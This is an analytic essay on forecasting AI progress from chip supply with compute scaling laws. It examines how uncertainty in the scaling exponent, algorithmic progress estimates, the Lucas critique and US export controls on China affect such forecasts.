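Forecasters who infer AI progress from the supply of chips need a value for the exponent before researchers have settled which theory is right. They estimate how much training compute a developer can get from its chips, use a scaling law to predict the loss from that compute, and then infer from the loss what the model will be able to do. The exponent's stability matters for the second step. The other two steps have their own errors, which depend on how efficiently the developer uses its hardware, whether it runs short of text, whether it trains on a stronger model's output (distillation), and how loss relates to success at real tasks.

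### The Direct Approach

The Direct Approach, an early forecast by the research organisation Epoch AI, goes through all three steps. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much text an expert would have to read to tell a model's writing from a human's. They assume that if the expert can't do so over the length of a scientific paper, the model is at least as competent as the people who write such papers.

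For an ideal judge, the answer follows from the reducible loss. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of real text, so each token supplies, on average, $L - E$ nats of evidence about who wrote it. A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90 per cent confidence needs about $0.8 \ln 9 = 1.76$ nats. People use evidence less efficiently, by a slowdown factor $s$, so the number of tokens they need is

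$$k \approx \frac{1.76\,s}{L-E}$$

Substituting $L - E = KC^{-\gamma}$ and solving for compute gives

$$C \approx \left(\frac{K\,k}{1.76\,s}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

The compute estimate is very sensitive to $\gamma$ because it depends on the power $1/\gamma$. A developer needs about 2.8 million times as much compute to fool the judge for ten times as long if $\gamma$ is 0.155, but about 400,000 times as much if it is 0.178.

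Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimated the year in which "effective" compute would exceed this requirement. It calculated effective compute by multiplying projected spending, the compute that each dollar buys, and expected algorithmic progress. The median estimate was 2029, and the 90th percentile was 2084. The central settings, about 21,000 tokens and a slowdown of 53, imply a reducible loss of 0.0044 nats, compared with 0.157 for Chinchilla under the refitted law. Reaching a loss of 0.0044 would take about $6 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP with the original constants and $3 \times 10^{32}$ with the refitted ones. Epoch AI treated such figures as upper bounds and adjusted them downwards.

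Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports a similar shift. Running Epoch AI's Python notebook with the refitted constants instead of the original ones moved the median requirement from $10^{36}$ to $10^{34}$ FLOP and the median date from 2054 to 2044. (The notebook's other settings differ from those of the interactive model, so its dates are later.)

The Chinchilla runs can't support an extrapolation this long. The standard error of the refitted floor is 0.03 nats, nearly seven times the reducible loss that the forecast requires. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the scaling law strictly applies only to the model and dataset it came from.

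The interactive model allows for uncertain exponents by giving $\alpha$ and $\beta$ a standard deviation of 0.05 each. But changing $\alpha$ by 0.05 changes the size penalty of a 10-billion-parameter model by a factor of about 3, while changing the coefficient $A$ by one standard deviation changes it by less than a tenth. In a real fit, $A$ would offset the change in $\alpha$. Here it varies too little to do so, and many of the simulated curves would miss the Chinchilla data badly.

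### What a tenfold cut does to the loss

The table shows how reducible loss would change if a developer's compute were cut to a tenth, under four published estimates of $\gamma$: Ferbach and colleagues' AdamW fit, Porian and colleagues' tuned runs, and the original and refitted Chinchilla laws. The last column shows how much a new method would have to lower reducible loss, at equal compute, to make up for the cut.

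| $\gamma$ | Reducible loss after the cut | Improvement needed at equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.074 | 1.19 times as high | 16% |
| 0.100 | 1.26 times as high | 21% |
| 0.155 | 1.43 times as high | 30% |
| 0.178 | 1.51 times as high | 34% |

Forecasts of total loss differ less than these figures suggest, because the fits with a lower exponent also have a lower irreducible loss. In Ferbach and colleagues' fit, about 65 per cent of the loss is reducible, so a tenfold cut in compute raises total loss by about 12 per cent. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, about 32 per cent is reducible, and the same cut raises total loss by about 14 per cent. The forecasts are this close only near the compute budgets at which each group trained its models.

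If all methods share the same exponents, a method with a compute multiplier of 10 cancels the tenfold cut whatever the value of $\gamma$. Under the refitted law at $10^{24}$ FLOP, that multiplier is equivalent to lowering total loss by only about 2.5 per cent, but single changes rarely achieve this. The new optimizers and mixture-of-experts designs described earlier give multipliers of at most about 2.4, so a developer would have to combine several such changes, whose benefits may overlap. Ardalani and colleagues' fits imply a much larger gain from removing exact duplicates, but a developer that already removes them wouldn't get that gain.

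A method that makes up for a tenfold cut in compute doesn't close the gap with an unrestricted rival that also adopts it. The rival still has ten times the compute, and its reducible loss is still 30 to 34 per cent lower, depending on which of the two Chinchilla exponents is used.

If the exponents differ, the multiplier depends on scale. Suppose the old method has a $\gamma$ of 0.178, and a restricted developer finds a new method that, in experiments at $10^{20}$ FLOP, reaches the loss the old one would reach with ten times the compute. The table shows the multiplier in larger runs if the new method's exponent is slightly lower, equal or slightly higher.

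| Compute used with the new method (FLOP) | Multiplier if $\gamma = 0.168$ | Multiplier if $\gamma = 0.178$ | Multiplier if $\gamma = 0.188$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $10^{22}$ | 7.7 | 10 | 13 |
| $10^{24}$ | 6.0 | 10 | 17 |
| $10^{26}$ | 4.6 | 10 | 22 |

A rival that has ten times the compute but still uses the old method is ahead wherever the new method's multiplier is below 10. As both developers scale up, the restricted one falls further behind if its method has the lower exponent and pulls ahead if it has the higher one. The developer might not know which column describes its own method, because comparing two series of training runs as good as Chinchilla's would probably not detect a difference of 0.01 in the exponent.

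### The Lucas critique

A developer that loses access to chips will look for ways to need fewer of them, so the curve fitted to its past models may not describe its future ones. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised economists for using equations fitted to past data to simulate new policies. The equations summarise decisions that depend on people's expectations, and a new policy can change those expectations. Households, for example, spend more of a rise in income if they expect it to last. An economist who estimates their spending from a period when most changes in income were temporary will underestimate their response to a permanent one.

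Lucas also argued that accurate short-term forecasts don't show that a model can be used to evaluate policies. Forecasters at the time often corrected their equations for recent errors, which kept the next year's forecast accurate even as the underlying relation drifted. Laboratories do something similar when they refit a scaling law for each new training recipe.

Export policy doesn't change the loss that a given training recipe reaches on a given text, so a scaling law fitted to that recipe stays valid for it. But policy can change which recipe developers choose, so a forecaster has to ask which of the law's constants developers could change by adapting.

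The coefficients $A$ and $B$ are the easiest to change. Better optimizers, cleaner text and newer network components all seem to act mainly on them, and a developer can test such changes in small runs. Developers also choose how to split compute between parameters and tokens. A developer that is short of chips for running its models might train smaller ones for longer, which raises the loss above the compute-optimal curve even though $A$, $B$ and the exponents stay the same.

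Adaptation might also change the exponents, but the evidence for this is weaker. The best language-model example is the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and poor tuning could explain part of the difference in their exponents. A restricted developer would also find it harder to confirm a better exponent, because the benefit appears in large runs that it may not have enough chips for.

No training method can lower the entropy of a fixed test text, but a developer can change $E$ by choosing different text. If the developer specialises in code, for instance, its losses will have a different floor, so a forecaster can't compare them directly with a rival's losses on general web pages.

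Some of this movement would happen without any restriction. If a restricted developer halves its compute needs in a year when everyone else does too, the controls haven't made it more efficient. Lucas makes the same distinction in a footnote, between drift caused by technological change and drift caused by people's adaptation.

### What the controls restrict

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 it issued a broader framework that sorted countries into three tiers and also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The government rescinded the framework that May, before its main obligations took effect. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the government did not replace it. The underlying export-control law remains in force.

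These rules restrict individual chips above certain performance thresholds rather than cutting a country's training compute by a known factor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that to limit total compute, officials would also have to detect diversion through other countries, block access through cloud services, and stop buyers from combining many weaker chips, none of which the controls themselves enable them to do.

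*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) adds that unsanctioned users in a restricted country can rent chips in data centres abroad. It identifies Huawei's Ascend 910C as the best Chinese-made AI chip. That chip is slower than NVIDIA's best, but according to the paper the gap probably won't last long. The tenfold cut is therefore only an illustration, and the size of the real reduction may be more uncertain than $\gamma$.

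### How Chinese developers have adapted

The best evidence on adaptation comes from *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more emphasis on saving compute. Around major US policy events, Chinese developers also increased their copying of open language-model projects much more than American developers did. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip NVIDIA designed to comply with the earlier restrictions.

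These findings are associations, and Chinese research might have moved in the same direction without the restrictions. Research grew in efficient fine-tuning, model compression, efficient inference (running a finished model) and AI on small devices. Most of this work reduces the resources needed to adapt or run a model, so it provides little evidence about $A$, $B$ or the exponents in pretraining.

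Pretraining research from Chinese laboratories fits the idea that coefficients are the easiest part of a scaling law to change. Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI in Beijing found a twofold gain from Muon, which is a change in the coefficient. They published the result, so unrestricted developers could use it too. Such work helps a restricted developer reach a given loss sooner, but it narrows the gap with unrestricted developers only if they are slower to adopt it.

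### How fast algorithms could make up for a cut

Estimates of algorithmic progress measure how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho, covering language models from 2012 to 2023, found that it fell by a factor of about 3 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, and estimated a higher factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

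*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with record-low training compute. The median slope is a 16-fold fall per year, and a subjectively weighted average is 60-fold. MIRI expects about a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. These rates include progress in post-training, so they can't be read as shifts in the pretraining law.

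*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3.5 a year. In the table, a developer's compute falls to a tenth of its previous level and stays there while its algorithms improve at the stated rate. Those improvements offset the cut after $12 \ln 10 / \ln r$ months, where $r$ is the factor by which algorithms improve each year.

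| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Months to offset a tenfold cut | Treatment of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study led by Ho | 3 times | 25 | One rate at every scale |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 22 | One multiplier at every scale |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times (1 to 50) | 15 (never to 7) | One overall rate |
| MIRI, from past models | 16 to 60 times | 10 to 7 | A rate for each capability level, then combined |
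| MIRI, expected next year | 20 times (2 to 200) | 9 (40 to 5) | One overall rate |

The first two estimates and the Direct Approach assume equal exponents, because they treat better algorithms as multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. The other overall rates apply to a restricted developer only if that factor doesn't depend on scale. MIRI's method lets the rate vary between capability levels before combining the rates, but models reached those levels in different years, so the variation doesn't measure a difference in exponents.

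Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect efficiency to improve more slowly for a developer with little compute. The compute behind notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, so researchers who track efficiency over time can mistake gains from larger scale for gains from newer ideas. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate analysis by Whitfill suggesting that correcting for this kind of bias could reduce the estimated 22,000-fold gain by about a factor of ten. Over the 11 years, that would lower the yearly gain from about 2.5 times to 2.0 times. If much of the historical gain came from methods that work best at large scale, a developer with a fixed, small budget would have missed part of it.

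### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues go further and assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. They forecast a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. They assume this horizon depends on training compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

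They applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which spending on compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Models would complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. The slowdown in this forecast comes from spending, but the same calculation would apply to a shortage of chips.

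The test of the model is limited. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope relating log horizon to log compute explained 91 per cent of the variation left after fitting a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark. The Llama 3.1 models all trained on the same text regardless of size, so some were further from compute-optimal than others. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with the Chinchilla law, the share rose to 95 per cent, but the correction assumes that Chinchilla's constants hold for two other developers' text and tokenizers. The curve also flattened somewhat among the largest models, which would mean that extra compute lengthens the horizon less than the forecast assumes.

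The forecast dates are already in doubt. They assume a time horizon that doubles every seven months, but *Time Horizon 1.1*, published by the evaluation group METR in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If compute didn't accelerate to match, the time horizon and compute no longer grow in the fixed proportion that the model requires.

This model and the Lucas critique have opposite implications for a restricted developer. OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the model implies that a developer with a permanently tenfold smaller research budget would end up with a horizon about a tenth as long, partly because it would run fewer experiments. But the basic model has no term for methods learned from other developers' papers, or for a shift of effort towards saving compute, which could reduce the loss. Nobody has measured whether these would outweigh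 the effect of running fewer experiments.

### How much the law can support

The case for using compute as a predictor depends on loss being regular within a recipe. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) describes scaling laws as "surprisingly portable" across architectures and numerical precisions, and argues that they make it possible to forecast progress. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* calls useful compute the most important determinant of progress, and expects performance to be fairly predictable over short horizons. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss and StepFun's prediction for its 25-billion-parameter model support the case for compute, since both developers extrapolated their own recipes.

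Errors in $\gamma$ also have a fairly small effect on predictions of loss from compute. After a tenfold cut in compute, the two Chinchilla exponents give reducible losses that differ by only about 5 per cent. The multiplier matters more. Without a better method, the cut raises a developer's reducible loss by 43 to 51 per cent. With a method worth twice the compute, the rise is 28 to 33 per cent, and with one worth five times the compute it is 11 to 13 per cent.

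By contrast, an estimate of compute inferred from loss depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose a restricted developer's reducible loss is 20 per cent higher than its rival's. That gap corresponds to a difference in compute of a factor of $1.2^{1/\gamma}$, which is 2.8 if $\gamma$ is 0.178, 3.2 if it is 0.155 and 6.2 if it is 0.10. The forecaster also has to know the loss floor to calculate the 20 per cent. When forecasters use a gap in loss to estimate how many months one country lags another, the estimate contains the error from converting loss to compute as well as the error in the rate of algorithmic progress.

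Compute thresholds in regulation have a similar weakness. A rule might cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP because they are expected to have worrying abilities. If training methods became ten times as efficient, a developer could reach the same loss with $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the rule wouldn't apply. Even with no improvement in methods, estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146 between fits that described the same ladder of training runs about equally well.

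The objection is therefore strongest against forecasts of when someone will reach a given loss, and much weaker against forecasts of how much a given cut in compute will raise the loss of a developer that keeps its training recipe.

### What a careful forecaster would report

Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend that forecasts cover the whole family of fits that match the data almost equally well, instead of relying on one. The two curves used earlier to show how the constants trade off are a small example. They nearly coincide between $10^{18}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP, although $\gamma$ is 0.178 in the first and 0.150 in the second. The table shows how much a cut from $10^{24}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP raises the loss under each curve, depending on how much the developer's methods improve.

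| Compute multiplier from new methods | Rise in loss, first curve (nats) | Rise in loss, second curve (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The curves give fairly similar estimates of how much the cut changes the loss, but different estimates of the loss itself. Before the cut, they predict losses of 1.960 and 1.873 nats. This difference of 0.087 is about as large as the effect of losing nine tenths of the compute. A forecaster should therefore report the change in loss separately from its level, and give a much wider range for the level.

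The forecaster should give the multiplier its own range and state who can use the new methods. If the methods are public, the forecaster should apply them to both developers, and the one with restricted chips remains at a disadvantage. A forecaster who uses one multiplier at every scale should state that this assumes equal exponents and show how the forecast changes if the exponents differ by 0.01, which current ladders can't rule out.

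The forecast should also give the range of compute used in the fit. Both curves in the example are fitted to training runs of at most $10^{21}$ FLOP, so the prediction at $10^{24}$ extrapolates a thousandfold. A developer with its own runs at $10^{23}$ FLOP would need to extrapolate only tenfold, but outside forecasters seldom have access to the losses from such runs.
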